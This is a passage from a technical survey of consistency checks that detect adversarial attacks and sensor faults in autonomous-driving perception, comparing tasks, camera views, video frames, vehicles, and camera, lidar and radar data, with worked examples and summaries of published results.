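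But this attack didn't optimise against the actual check. The check uses each pixel's final class, which gives PGD no useful gradient because a tiny change in the network's scores usually leaves the class unchanged. The attacker instead used the smoother edge-consistency term from training, with two different weights. A better substitute might have worked, so the experiment doesn't show that the method "cannot be fooled even if the attacker has white box knowledge".

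### Matching boxes and masks

The edge check averages over the whole image, so a change confined to a small area might barely affect it. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) compares individual objects instead. One network draws a box around each object it detects. Another performs instance segmentation, which gives each object a mask of the pixels it covers. A box and a mask match if they have the same class and their IoU is above a threshold such as 0.5.

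The check calculates the share of boxes that have a match and the share of masks that have a match. Its score is the harmonic mean of the two:

C = 2 × C_box × C_mask / (C_box + C_mask)

The score simplifies to twice the number of matches divided by the total number of boxes and masks. If the networks produce 10 boxes and 8 masks with 7 matches, the score is 14/18, or 0.78. If an attack raises the number of boxes to 20 and leaves only 2 matches, the score falls to 4/28, or 0.14.

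A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two shares, which is useful when an attack makes one network report hundreds of false objects. If there are 200 boxes and 8 masks, and each mask matches one box, then 4% of the boxes and 100% of the masks have a match. The ordinary average of these shares is 52%, but the harmonic mean is 8%. The formula is undefined when both networks find nothing, so developers have to decide how to treat an empty scene.

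Chen and colleagues tested the check on 1,000 driving images. They paired each of six detection networks with each of five instance segmentation networks, which gave 30 pairs. They attacked each network in turn with 40 steps of PGD, allowing each colour value to change by up to 16 on a scale of 255. The AUC was above 0.85 for every pair and 0.999 for the best.

### Why similar networks did best

The best pairs consisted of networks with similar designs and backbones. This is surprising because similar networks tend to share weaknesses, so an attack on one often works on the other, as it did here. An attack on Faster R-CNN, an object detector, reduced its mean average precision from 30.2 to 0.18. The same attacked images reduced the precision of Mask R-CNN, a segmentation network with the same type of backbone, from 19.8 to 1.5.

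However, the attack caused the two networks to report false objects that differed in number, size and class. For example, Faster R-CNN reported many more false riders and motorcycles than Mask R-CNN did. Both outputs were full of unrelated errors, so almost nothing matched, and the average score for some pairs fell close to zero.

When the networks had different backbones, the attack often fooled only its target. The other network still found most of the real objects, and some of these could match the target's remaining output. Such pairs also agreed less on clean images, where one segmentation network, Mask2Former, predicted far too many objects. Both effects narrowed the gap between clean and attacked images, which lowered the AUC.

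This result may depend on the kind of error that the attack causes. False objects from different networks rarely coincide, as the earlier comparison of false boxes and misses showed. An attack that erased objects could also transfer between similar networks, but then both would miss the same pedestrian and their outputs would agree. The experiments on the 30 pairs did not test erasing attacks separately, so they are weak evidence for always choosing similar backbones.

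In a road test, Chen and colleagues printed a stop sign with a pattern designed to hide it from the detector and drove towards it from 50 metres away. The detector failed at 25 and 20 metres, but the attack did not transfer to the segmentation network, which still found the sign, and the check recorded an alarm. The test therefore shows that the comparison works on a physical object when only one network fails.

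### An attack on both networks and the check

An attacker who knows about the check can target both networks at once. Chen and colleagues first tried a joint attack that aimed only to increase both networks' errors. They then built an adaptive attack that also rewarded similarity between the two networks' object proposals, the candidate objects each network produces before filtering out duplicates. The results for one pair of networks were as follows:

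| Target of the attack | Detector's precision | Segmentation network's precision | Mean consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Segmentation network | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Both networks | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Both networks and the check | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The adaptive attack raised the score from 0.34 to 0.52 and still left both networks almost useless. The attacker therefore gave up very little damage to make the outputs more consistent, despite the conflict Klingner and colleagues described between those two goals. However, the score remained well below the 0.91 of clean images, and the AUC was 0.95 even when the attack put nearly all its weight on consistency.

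This is stronger evidence than most defences have, but it covers only a small part of what an attacker could try. All the attacks on the image pairs were versions of PGD, and they used only one formula to measure similarity between the outputs. That formula compared the raw proposals, whereas the check compares the final boxes and masks. The AUC also fell as the attack put more weight on consistency, and the researchers acknowledge that a better formula might strengthen the attack. Judging by its precision figures, the pair in the table had different types of backbone, so these results do not show how well the recommended similar pairs would resist attack. A shared type of backbone might make it easier to steer both outputs towards the same mistake.

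The main tests also used strong perturbations, which are the easiest to detect. At a quarter of that strength, the attack on Faster R-CNN still cut its precision by more than a third, from 30.2 to 18.7. Weaker perturbations were harder to detect reliably, as they had been for the edge check. Attacks on other kinds of check raise further problems, especially when the attacker can place objects in the scene.

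### Does training on several tasks make a network harder to fool?

A check can flag an attacked image, but it doesn't restore the correct outputs. A network that resisted the attack would be more useful, though resistance usually lowers accuracy. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt Faster R-CNN with the published method RobustDet, its precision under attack rose from 0.18 to 6.2, but its precision on clean images fell from 30.2 to 19.8. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) argued in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* that training a network on several tasks could provide some resistance without this loss.

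Their theory starts from the gradient of the loss, which describes how quickly the loss changes when the pixels change. For very small perturbations, the damage that an attacker can do is proportional to the size of this gradient. If a network has M tasks with equal weight, the gradient of its total loss is the average of the M separate gradients. Gradients that point in unrelated directions partly cancel, so their average is smaller. If the gradients are equally large on average and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the formula simplifies to

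vulnerability ∝ √((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M)

With four unrelated tasks, the vulnerability is half that of a single task. If the correlation between tasks is 0.5, the vulnerability is 79% of the single-task level, and adding more tasks cannot reduce it below 71%.

This theorem is about damage averaged over all the tasks, so it gives little assurance against an attack on only one of them. Mao and colleagues therefore also tested attacks on a single task. They trained 110 networks on Taskonomy, each with a main task and one additional task, and attacked the main task with PGD. Of the 110 networks, 90 did better under attack than a network trained on the main task alone. The average relative improvement over all 110 was 10.23%, and accuracy on clean images also improved slightly on average.

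However, the absolute gains could be small. On Cityscapes, a strong PGD attack reduced a single-task network's segmentation score (mean IoU) from 48.6% to 10.2%. For a network that had also learned to reconstruct its input image, the score fell from 49.6% to 11.2%. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, had a much larger effect. Under the Houdini attack, it raised the single-task score from 5.0% to 17.1%, and adding depth estimation raised the score to 19.5%.

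Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, tested the claim more widely, with 935 multi-task models built from 11 Taskonomy tasks. They confirmed it for attacks that limit the total change to the image, but adding tasks did not reliably help against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. Results were worse with larger backbones. When the attacker targeted one task, 80% of the multi-task models with either of two larger ResNet backbones were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts.

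Ghamizi and colleagues argue that the choice of tasks matters more than their number. They prove that, when tasks are weighted equally, a bound on the vulnerability a new task adds depends on that task's own vulnerability and that of the most vulnerable task already present. In one experiment with 20 pairs of tasks, the additional task made the main task less vulnerable in 11 pairs and more vulnerable in nine. Segmentation became more vulnerable with every additional task they tried, while surface normal estimation always became less vulnerable.

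The type of attack could even reverse the result. One task was to find occlusion edges, where one object partly hides another. Under PGD, the error of a network trained only on this task rose by 22.6 times its clean value, and adding segmentation reduced the rise to 12.9 times. Under Auto-PGD, a stronger attack that adjusts its own step size, the error rose by 82 times its clean value with the single task and by 135 times with segmentation added. The additional task had made PGD less effective without making the network more robust.

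The weights given to the tasks can also make a network seem more robust than it is. For the edge and segmentation network, adjusting the weights reduced the rise in error under PGD from 12.9 to 6.4 times, but the rise under Auto-PGD was still 126 times. This may explain part of the dispute. When testing attacks on a single task, Mao and colleagues gave the additional tasks small weights, chosen to suit the main task, whereas Ghamizi and colleagues used equal weights in their main comparison. Mao and colleagues used several attacks with up to 100 steps, but not Auto-PGD, which might have removed some of the improvement they found.

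Ghamizi and colleagues don't reject multi-task training altogether. Even under Auto-PGD, four of the five tasks in their equal-weight comparison were less vulnerable when trained with at least one of the other tasks, although the difference for segmentation was tiny. Finding a good partner task may not require training every combination at full size, because vulnerability with a small backbone correlated at 0.94 with vulnerability with a larger one. The later paper *GAT* (Ghamizi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combined additional tasks with adversarial training instead of relying on the tasks alone.

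## What does comparing camera views and successive frames reveal?

These comparisons use a second image of the same scene, from another camera or from the same camera a moment later, whereas the checks between tasks used a single image. If we know where an object is in the first image, geometry limits where it can appear in the second.

### The geometry

A pixel gives the direction of an object but not its distance. The object lies somewhere on a ray from the camera, and a second camera sees that ray as a line across its own image, known as the epipolar line. If one detector finds a car, the other should find it somewhere on this line. Knowing the distance narrows the line to a point. For two parallel cameras side by side, the object's position differs between the images by

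d = f × B / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras and Z is the distance to the object. With f = 1,000 pixels and cameras 0.7 metres apart, a car 10 metres away shifts by 70 pixels and a car 50 metres away by 14.

On flat ground, the check doesn't need the distance, because a 3 × 3 matrix maps each ground point in one view to the matching point in the other. The matrix has eight unknowns, and each pair of matching points gives two equations, so four pairs are enough to find it. *Adversarial Attacks in a Multi-view Setting* (Tarchoun, Alouani and colleagues, 2021) uses such a matrix to transfer patterns between camera views.

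Correct detections can still fail such a check. One reason is parallax, the shift of near objects against the background when the viewpoint changes. Suppose a camera 2.5 metres above the ground films a pedestrian who is 1.7 metres tall and 10 metres away. The ray through the top of the pedestrian's head reaches the ground 31 metres from the camera, so the matrix maps the head to a point on the road 21 metres behind the pedestrian. For a camera to the side, that point would lie in a different direction from the pedestrian. The check should therefore compare the feet, which are on the ground.

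But parked cars often hide a pedestrian's feet. If the visible part ends 1 metre above the ground, the bottom of the box corresponds to a ground point almost 7 metres too far away. If a car hides the pedestrian from one camera completely, the check has to determine that this camera couldn't have seen anyone there.

Calibration errors matter most at long range. If one of the two side-by-side cameras turns by half a degree, everything in its image moves by about 9 pixels. The car at 50 metres then shifts between the two images by 5 or 23 pixels instead of 14, depending on the direction of the turn, and appears to be 133 or 31 metres away. A tolerance wide enough to accept such errors will also accept some false positions.

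### Do attacks survive a change of view?

Comparing views exposes an attack only if the attack fails, or works differently, in at least one of them. Many physical attacks use an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that causes a detector to miss an object or report a false one. Tarchoun and colleagues trained patches to hide people from the detector YOLOv2, inserted them digitally into photographs, and used the matrix to show how the patches would look from other angles. They photographed 18 people from seven angles, and the detector found everyone without a patch. The table shows the percentage it found with a patch.

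| Views used to train the patch | 5° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 150° | 175° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 71 | 75 | 92 | 39 | 93 | 93 | 83 |
| 90° and 60° | 65 | 72 | 100 | 28 | 96 | 82 | 83 |

The first patch hid most people at 90° but few at 120°, so comparing those two views would usually have exposed it. Adding the 60° view to training strengthened the patch at 90° but not at 60°.

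The results were less clear on Wildtrack, a dataset of pedestrians filmed by seven cameras. In one view, the patch reduced the share of people found from 23% to 21%. In another, it reduced the share from 44% to 7%, even though Tarchoun and colleagues had fitted the patch to a different camera. The detector also performed poorly without any attack. In one view, it found only 17% of the people visible in both that view and its paired view. A check that compared this detector's outputs across cameras would raise alarms constantly.

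An attacker can also design a patch for several cameras at once. Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems*, trained patches on simulated images from three camera positions to make detectors report a false object, such as a stop sign. They then showed the patches on a screen to three real cameras 70 cm apart, each with its own YOLOv3 detector. Compared with an earlier method, 11% more of the new patches fooled all three cameras, and 71% fooled at least one, up from 51%. The earlier method was also sensitive to rotation. Its "person" patches fooled all three cameras 48% of the time when shown directly, but only 3% when shown on a simulated, rotated billboard.

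The screen was only 1 to 2 metres from the central camera, so neighbouring cameras saw it from directions 19 to 35 degrees apart. At 20 metres, their directions would differ by 2 degrees. Front cameras on one car therefore have almost the same view of a distant patch and probably offer less protection than the widely spaced views in the table.

If a patch causes the same error in every camera view, comparing positions won't expose it. The printed pattern is at one place in the street, so the boxes around it line up across all the views and only the label is wrong.

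### When one network combines all the views

Some detectors combine the camera views inside the network instead of producing a separate output for each. Tarchoun and colleagues suggested using these detectors as a defence, since an attacker would have to defeat every view. Răduţoiu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a patch designed for a single-view detector worked poorly against a multi-view one.

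A patch designed for the multi-view network is much more effective. *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (Alam, Alouani and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on MVDeTr, which projects features from all seven Wildtrack cameras onto a shared map of the ground. For each point on the map, a transformer then selects a few features to use from any of the views. The attack redirects this selection towards the patches, so a patch in one camera's view can affect how the network interprets the others. The attack worked even when the patches that redirected the selection and the patches that caused the errors were in different cameras' views.

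Alam and colleagues reduced detection accuracy to zero with patches covering 0.1% of the total image area, roughly one patch in each of three cameras. The accuracy score subtracts both missed people and false detections, so zero means there were at least as many errors as people. The researchers assumed full access to the network and added the patches digitally, so a real attack would be harder.

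With seven separate detectors, three patched cameras would leave four unaffected outputs to compare with the rest. MVDeTr produces one joint output from all seven cameras, so the system can no longer test whether the views agree. To keep an independent check, developers would have to run at least some single-view detectors alongside the combined network.

### Does the object move like its label?

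A system can use successive frames to check an object's label against its movement. In a single frame, an object labeled "person" in the middle of the road could be a pedestrian crossing in front of the stationary camera car or a misclassified car ahead. If the object stays in the middle of the image while the camera car drives at 40 miles per hour, it is almost certainly not a pedestrian.

Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, built PercepGuard, which checks whether an object's movement fits its label. An ordinary detector labels each object, and a tracker links its boxes across frames. A small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, then predicts the object's class from only the position, height and width of each box. If this class differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. About five frames are enough. The researchers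 put this at 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second, but their test videos had five frames a second, so the five frames covered nearly a second of movement.

PercepGuard wrongly flagged 5% of the objects that nobody had attacked in real driving videos with five classes of object, and 8% in simulated videos. At the 5% rate, a street with 20 tracked objects would produce one false alarm on average. Man and colleagues recommend sending the planning software a warning instead of telling it to ignore a flagged object.

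The main attack made the detector label a car as a person. The adaptive attacker also tried to change the boxes so that the recurrent network would output "person". The table gives the share of successful misclassifications that PercepGuard flagged. Patch sizes are in pixels, for a 416 × 416 image.

| Version of the check | Videos | Attack | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes only | Real | Unaware of the check, any patch size | 99.6–100% |
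| Boxes only | Real | Adaptive, 20 × 20 patch | 98.7% |
| Boxes only | Real | Adaptive, 60 × 60 patch | 85.7% |
| Boxes only | Real | Adaptive, over half the image | 42.4% |
| Boxes and speeds | Simulated | Adaptive, 60 × 60 patch | 99.4% |
| Boxes and speeds | Simulated | Adaptive, large area | 96.9% |

The adaptive attack can work by making the boxes tall and narrow without moving them. When the camera car follows another car at the same speed, the car ahead barely moves in the image, and a pedestrian in front of a stopped camera car barely moves either. Adding the camera car's speed and the object's relative speed separates these cases. This probably explains much of the improvement in the last two rows, but the videos also changed, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the speeds. The detection rate for the 60 × 60 patch fell to 85.3% when the attacker could falsify the car's speed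 sensor.

For road tests, the researchers attached a 40-inch monitor to the back of a truck or projected images onto the truck from the car behind. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. It missed two in which both vehicles were moving at 2 miles per hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. All the adaptive patches failed, partly because the detector's boxes were unstable under real conditions. However, the monitor was only large enough for the equivalent of the 20 × 20 patch, so these tests did not include the larger patches that had been most successful on video.

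PercepGuard can't detect an attack that removes an object, because that leaves no track to examine. It also doesn't determine the correct label. In *PhySense*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) try to both detect and correct misclassifications through consistency reasoning. They report detecting over 99% of misclassifications and correcting 98% on average across their datasets. Results were slightly lower in 8.6 hours of driving with a Tesla Model 3 because of occlusion.

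### Learning what consistent images look like

PercepGuard needs boxes and labels, which some driving systems don't produce because one network turns camera images directly into steering and braking. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) designed a check for these systems that uses only the images. It receives images from three cameras with overlapping views at two moments, 0.05 seconds apart, and condenses each image into 64 numbers. One transformer relates the three cameras to one another, and a second relates the two moments. The check then classifies the images as normal or as showing one of three known attacks. These attacks blur the image with sound waves that disturb the camera's stabiliser, add false objects through small pixel changes, or create coloured strips through electromagnetic interference.

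AD² was trained on 11,210 simulated examples and tested on 4,450 from a different route. It classified every test example correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds for each. An existing detector with about 20 times as many parameters classified 98.1% correctly.

These perfect scores are for the same three attacks that AD² saw in training, carried out by attackers who knew nothing about the check. The scores also don't show that AD² relies on inconsistency. The attacks altered all the camera images, and in some examples they altered both moments, which left no clean picture for comparison. AD² may simply have learned to recognise blur and coloured strips. Methods that were not trained on the attacks did much worse. One, which looked for images unlike the normal ones, detected the blur perfectly but had an AUC of only 0.5 for the false objects. Sahu and colleagues leave adaptive attacks and real-world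 tests to future work.

### Adding up small mismatches

A check that judges each frame separately can miss a slow drift, because no single mismatch exceeds the threshold. Quinonez, Safaoui and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Reality*, therefore keep a running total S of the mismatch r between two measurements of the same vehicle:

S(k + 1) = max(0, S(k) + r(k) − b)

The allowance b is slightly larger than the usual mismatch, so the total stays near zero when nothing is wrong. Suppose the usual mismatch is 0.2 metres, the allowance is 0.3 metres and the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 2. If an attacker holds the mismatch at 0.4 metres, the total grows by 0.1 per frame and sets off the alarm after 21 frames, or about two seconds at ten frames a second. An attacker who keeps the mismatch below 0.3 metres never triggers the alarm. Quinonez and colleagues applied the method to a camera and a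 lidar on one vehicle, but it could also track mismatches between two cameras.

### Views from other vehicles

In collaborative perception, vehicles share sensor data so that each can detect objects behind obstacles and beyond its own sensor range. In most research systems, vehicles share features, which are the intermediate outputs of a neural network, and each vehicle combines the features it receives with its own. An attacker who controls one of the vehicles can corrupt the combined result by sending altered features.

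*CP-Guard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) uses the receiving vehicle's own view as the reference. The vehicle produces a map of its surroundings from its own lidar. It then splits the other vehicles into two groups, combines its features with those of each group, and compares the two resulting maps with its own. If a map is similar enough, the vehicle accepts the whole group. Otherwise it splits the group again, until it has isolated the dishonest members or found enough honest ones. With 16 other vehicles, one of them dishonest, this takes 8 comparisons instead of 16.

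In simulation, the mean IoU of the map was 37.1 with the vehicle's own data alone and 40.5 with honest data from other vehicles. A PGD attack reduced it to 14.3, and CP-Guard restored it to 39.3. The defence therefore kept about two-thirds of the benefit of sharing, although a vehicle that ignored all the others would have lost only 3.4 points. CP-Guard's threshold needed careful tuning, because the score fell to 26.0 when the threshold was too lenient and let in dishonest data, and back towards 37.1 when it was too strict and excluded honest data.

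CP-Guard doesn't need a majority of honest vehicles, because each group has to match the vehicle's own map. Hu and colleagues tested cases in which 20% to 80% of the vehicles were dishonest, but for these they reported only the average number of comparisons, between 4.8 and 8, and not how often the check identified the right vehicles. The experiment therefore doesn't establish what share of dishonest vehicles CP-Guard can tolerate. Other vehicles are also most useful where a vehicle's own view is blocked, and there an honest report of a pedestrian behind a lorry conflicts with that view just as a false report would. *CP-Guard+* (2025) checks the shared features instead, so it doesn't need to produce trial maps for comparison.

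Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, don't trust even the receiving vehicle, because an attacker might have interfered with its lidar. They instead compare each frame's output with the previous frame's. They divide the number of matching boxes by the number of distinct boxes in the two frames, so two frames with 10 boxes each and 9 matches score 9/11, or 0.82. Frames without an attack averaged around 0.8, while attacked frames rarely exceeded 0.3.

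For each new frame, the method randomly splits the vehicles into two groups and tests each group's combined output against the reference. If k vehicles are dishonest, the probability that a group contains none of them is about 1/2ᵏ, so a pass rate of one quarter suggests two dishonest vehicles. The method also counts how often each vehicle belongs to a group that passes, and excludes the vehicles with the lowest counts.

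This design allows for all but one of the vehicles being dishonest. Yu and colleagues report that it needed an average of 2.5 tests per frame and restored detection precision to between 79.4% and 86.9% of its level before the attack. But it assumes that the first frame is correct and that the same vehicles remain dishonest throughout. If a false frame became the reference, honest vehicles could appear dishonest.

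Checks of this kind work best against large changes, such as added or missing objects. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) tested attacks that only slightly shifted real objects. Existing checks between vehicles caught fewer than 13% of these attacks, while a new check focused on safety-critical objects caught 58% to 84% with a false alarm rate of 5%.

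## What does comparing cameras, lidar and radar reveal?

Two cameras on the same car can both fail in darkness or glare, because they depend on the same light. Lidar and radar send out their own signals, so comparing them with a camera can expose errors that affect every camera view.

### What each sensor measures

A camera records the brightness and colour of light from each direction. Its images can be used to distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian or a red light from a green one, but they don't measure distance directly. Lidar times a laser pulse on its way to a surface and back, so an echo after 200 nanoseconds puts the surface 30 metres away. It produces a point cloud, a set of 3D positions without colour. Radar measures speed as well as distance, because movement towards or away from the sensor changes the frequency of the echo, though a pedestrian crossing at a right angle produces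 almost no change.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Loses detail | Works | Works |
| Glare | Loses detail | Can lose range in strong direct light | Works |
| Fog | Loses contrast | Loses range and picks up false echoes | Mostly works |
| Mirror-like surfaces | Can show reflected objects | Can lose the echo or measure too great a distance | Can report reflected objects |
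| Small or distant objects | Many pixels | Few points | Very few points |

Sensor resolution limits what a comparison can prove. Suppose a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically. A pedestrian reflects about 14 of them at 50 metres, but only three or four at 100 metres. In the image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the pedestrian still covers about 85 pixels at 100 metres. *VaLID* (2024), a method for combining lidar and camera detections, notes that lidar performs poorly on complex and distant objects. If only the camera detects a pedestrian, that is much weaker evidence of a camera error at 100 metres than at 20 metres.

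### Comparing lidar and camera detections

The check first has to work out where each lidar point would appear in the image. If q is the point's position relative to the lidar, its position relative to the camera is

(x, y, z) = Rq + t

where R is the rotation between the two sensors and t is the shift between them. With x pointing right, y down and z forward, the point appears at

u = f × x / z and v = f × y / z

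measured in pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length. Suppose the lidar sits half a metre above the camera and detects a point 20 metres ahead, 2 metres to the right and 1.5 metres below itself. The point is 1 metre below the camera, so with f = 1,000 it appears 100 pixels right of the centre and 50 pixels below it. The check must drop any point behind the camera, because the formula also gives those points a place in the image. A point 20 metres behind and 2 metres to the left would land 100 pixels to the right too.

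To match objects, the check projects the eight corners of each 3D lidar box onto the camera image, draws the smallest rectangle around them and calculates the rectangle's IoU with each camera box. It can then compare three properties.

The simplest check is whether both sensors detect the same object. A box from one sensor with no match from the other suggests a false detection by the first or a miss by the second, provided that the object was within range and in view of both. The nuScenes figures from Cao and colleagues showed that such conflicts are common even when nothing is broken, so a check can't report every unmatched box as a failure.

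Overlapping boxes in the image confirm only an object's direction, so IoU alone is not enough to compare positions. A car 1.8 metres wide at 20 metres covers 90 pixels, and so does an object twice as wide at 40 metres. The check should therefore also compare the camera's depth estimate with the median distance of the lidar points inside the box. The median is safer than the mean because some of those points usually belong to the background. If 14 points hit a pedestrian at 20 metres and 6 hit a wall at 40 metres, the mean is 26 metres but the median is 20.

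When two sensors detect something in the same place, it also matters whether their data indicate the same class of object. A camera detector might classify a life-size photograph on the back of a bus as a person, but the lidar points from the photograph form part of a large flat surface.

### Liu and Park's camera-lidar check

Liu and Park (2021), in *Seeing is Not Always Believing*, built a detector called LIFE that checks camera and lidar data for consistency. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, describes three tests that LIFE uses. The first matches the objects that the two sensors detect. The second compares distinctive points in the camera image with a depth image made from the lidar data. The third compares each sensor's data with a prediction of that data.

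These tests should complement one another. Object matching has nothing to compare on an empty road, but kerbs and walls can still supply points for the depth comparison. A prediction could help when a sensor's data changes suddenly, such as when someone blinds a camera with a bright light. *A Systematic Survey of Attack Detection and Prevention* (2022) lists the problems that LIFE can detect, including camera blinding, lidar spoofing (in which an attacker creates false lidar points), false and missed objects, rotation of either sensor, and errors in the lidar's distances.

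The evidence that LIFE works well is limited. The 2022 survey calls its performance on the KITTI dataset only average, and *Navigating Threats* notes that the tests covered only basic spoofing, which is the easiest case for any system with a camera. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found that ordinary fusion already provides some resistance to basic spoofing, because the false points don't match anything in the image. A spoofing attack that keeps the lidar points consistent with the camera would probably get past LIFE, according to Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles*.

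### Attacks on camera-radar fusion

A second kind of sensor doesn't guarantee that a fusion model will use it when the first one fails. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* tested this on five fusion models, two for object detection and three for depth estimation. The researchers altered the camera images or the radar data from nuScenes, but never both at once.

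Of the eight camera attacks, three imitated the blur from a dirty lens, and four imitated the motion blur that sound waves can cause. The eighth distorted part of the image, as an extra lens in front of the camera would. The three radar attacks gave points the wrong distance, added false points or removed real ones.

The table shows how vertical motion blur and the largest radar distance error affected four of the models. The percentages are changes from each model's result on clean data.

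| Model and measure | Weak blur | Medium blur | Strong blur | Radar distances off by 200% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT, detection precision | −20% | −25% | −25% | −4% |
| CRN, detection precision | −14% | −24% | −25% | −8% |
| DORN, depth error | +104% | +247% | +333% | +17% |
| Cam&mmWave, depth error | +251% | +392% | +412% | +13% |

The remaining depth model, RC-PDA, was less sensitive. In its more accurate version, the same blur raised the error by 48% to 175%.

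Depth error generally increased with the strength of the attack, but not in proportion. For Cam&mmWave, medium blur produced almost as much error as strong blur, and with another type of blur the error fell slightly at the highest setting. These figures measure how far the fused depth was from the true depth. The study did not measure the mismatch between camera and radar, so it doesn't show whether a consistency check would have detected the attacks.

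The radar attacks had little effect, but this is weak evidence that the models are robust. Removing 70% of the radar points increased depth error by only 2% to 4% and reduced detection precision by about 3%, which suggests that the models make little use of radar. A model that ignored radar completely would be immune to every radar attack, but radar could not help it when the camera failed.

The researchers also point out that detection models commonly propose objects from the camera image first and then keep only the radar points that fit those proposals. This removes many false radar points, but also the evidence of any real object that the camera missed, so a consistency check would need the radar data from before this filtering.

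### The proposed weighting by reliability

The study goes on to outline a fusion design that would give less weight to an unreliable sensor. One of its suggested measures compares the camera depth d_c with the radar depth d_r at the same place in the image:

e = |d_c − d_r| / (σ_c + σ_r + ε)

Here σ_c and σ_r are the estimated uncertainties of the camera and radar depths, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the camera depth is 30 metres and the radar depth is 24, with uncertainties of 2 metres and 1 metre, the score is 2. The system could also compare the two sensors' maps of occupied space, or compare the radar's speed measurement with the movement in the video.

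Dividing by the uncertainty lowers the score when a sensor becomes less certain. If blur raises the camera's estimated uncertainty to 8 metres, the score in this example falls to 0.67 although the depths are still 6 metres apart. The design therefore uses each sensor's uncertainty as a separate sign of reliability. From the uncertainties and the disagreement, it calculates a weight for each sensor, with the two weights adding up to 1. Where the two sensors' features are aligned, it can combine them as a weighted average. The weights could vary across the image, so that a distortion in one corner would not reduce trust in the rest of it.

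The researchers proposed this design but did not build or test it. The robustness figures in the table come from existing models that do not use it.

### Which sensor faults does fusion absorb?

Ordinary faults can be as damaging as attacks. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) simulated 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults in Baidu Apollo, a complete driving system that combines the two sensors. They generated 100 traffic scenarios for each fault and repeated the experiment ten times. They counted a case as a safety violation only if the car drove safely through the same scenario without the fault. Violations included collisions, running red lights, blocking other road users and failing to reach the destination.

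| Camera fault | Violations per 100 scenarios | Lidar fault | Violations per 100 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mist on the lens | 0.2 | Noise from faulty circuits | 51 |
| Rotated camera | 0.6 | Missing laser beams | 60.8 |
| Dust on the lens | 1.8 | Strong light | 65.7 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 10.2 | Signals from other lidars | 78.6 |
| Blur | 25 | Rain or snow on the sensor | 85.8 |
| Overexposure | 28.1 | Shifted lidar | 90.6 |
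| Broken lens | 34.2 | Rotated lidar | 95 |

A search algorithm adjusted each fault's settings to make the driving as risky as possible. The counts therefore indicate how much harm a fault can do, but would overstate how often a typical case of it causes trouble.

Fusion compensated for camera faults that left the outlines of objects mostly intact, such as mist and dust, but coped much less well with those that destroyed the outlines. It passed on nearly all the lidar faults. The difference between the sensors was greatest for rotation, where camera faults caused 0.6 violations and lidar faults caused 95. Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo relies on lidar to locate objects and uses the camera mainly to help identify them. Lidar can therefore compensate for a misaligned camera, but not vice versa.

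In the camera-radar models, by contrast, the camera was the critical sensor. Adding a sensor protects against faults in the sensors the system relies on least, so developers can't assume that each sensor will compensate for faults in the others.

Some errors affect a property that only one type of sensor measures. When a white balance fault gave the camera image a reddish tint, Apollo classified green lights as red and stopped. With a yellowish tint, it classified yellow lights as green and drove through. Lidar and radar don't measure colour, so comparing them with the camera would not reveal either mistake.

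Tian and colleagues then reproduced some of the faults on a real car, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They chose cases that had caused violations in simulation. The real car also failed in about 60% of the cases with a covered or dirty lens, about 80% of those with a rotated or shifted lidar, and 92% of those with strong light aimed at both sensors. These results support the simulation, but the percentages aren't general failure rates because the team deliberately chose harmful cases.

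The experiments measured how the car drove and did not include a separate consistency check. Such a check might have detected many of the faults that fusion let through. A rotated lidar, for example, places objects where the camera doesn't see them.

### A correct scan at the wrong time

Even a sensor that works perfectly can cause perception errors if its data arrives late. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called DejaVu that exploits this. The attacker gains access to the car's internal network and gives old sensor data a new timestamp, or disturbs the clocks that produce the timestamps. Fusion software pairs images and scans by timestamp, so it combines a current camera image with an outdated lidar scan.

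MVXNet is a network that detects objects from camera and lidar data. In tests on the KITTI dataset, delaying the lidar by one frame, about a tenth of a second, reduced the network's average precision from 84.1 to 9.7 for cars and from 87.6 to 34.2 for pedestrians. Delaying the camera by up to five frames made almost no difference.

The network probably still detected many of these cars but put them in the wrong place. In a tenth of a second, a car moving at 10 metres per second relative to the sensor travels 1 metre. If the car is 4 metres long, the IoU between its old and new positions is 0.6. Researchers often require an IoU of 0.7 for cars, so the detection would count as a miss.

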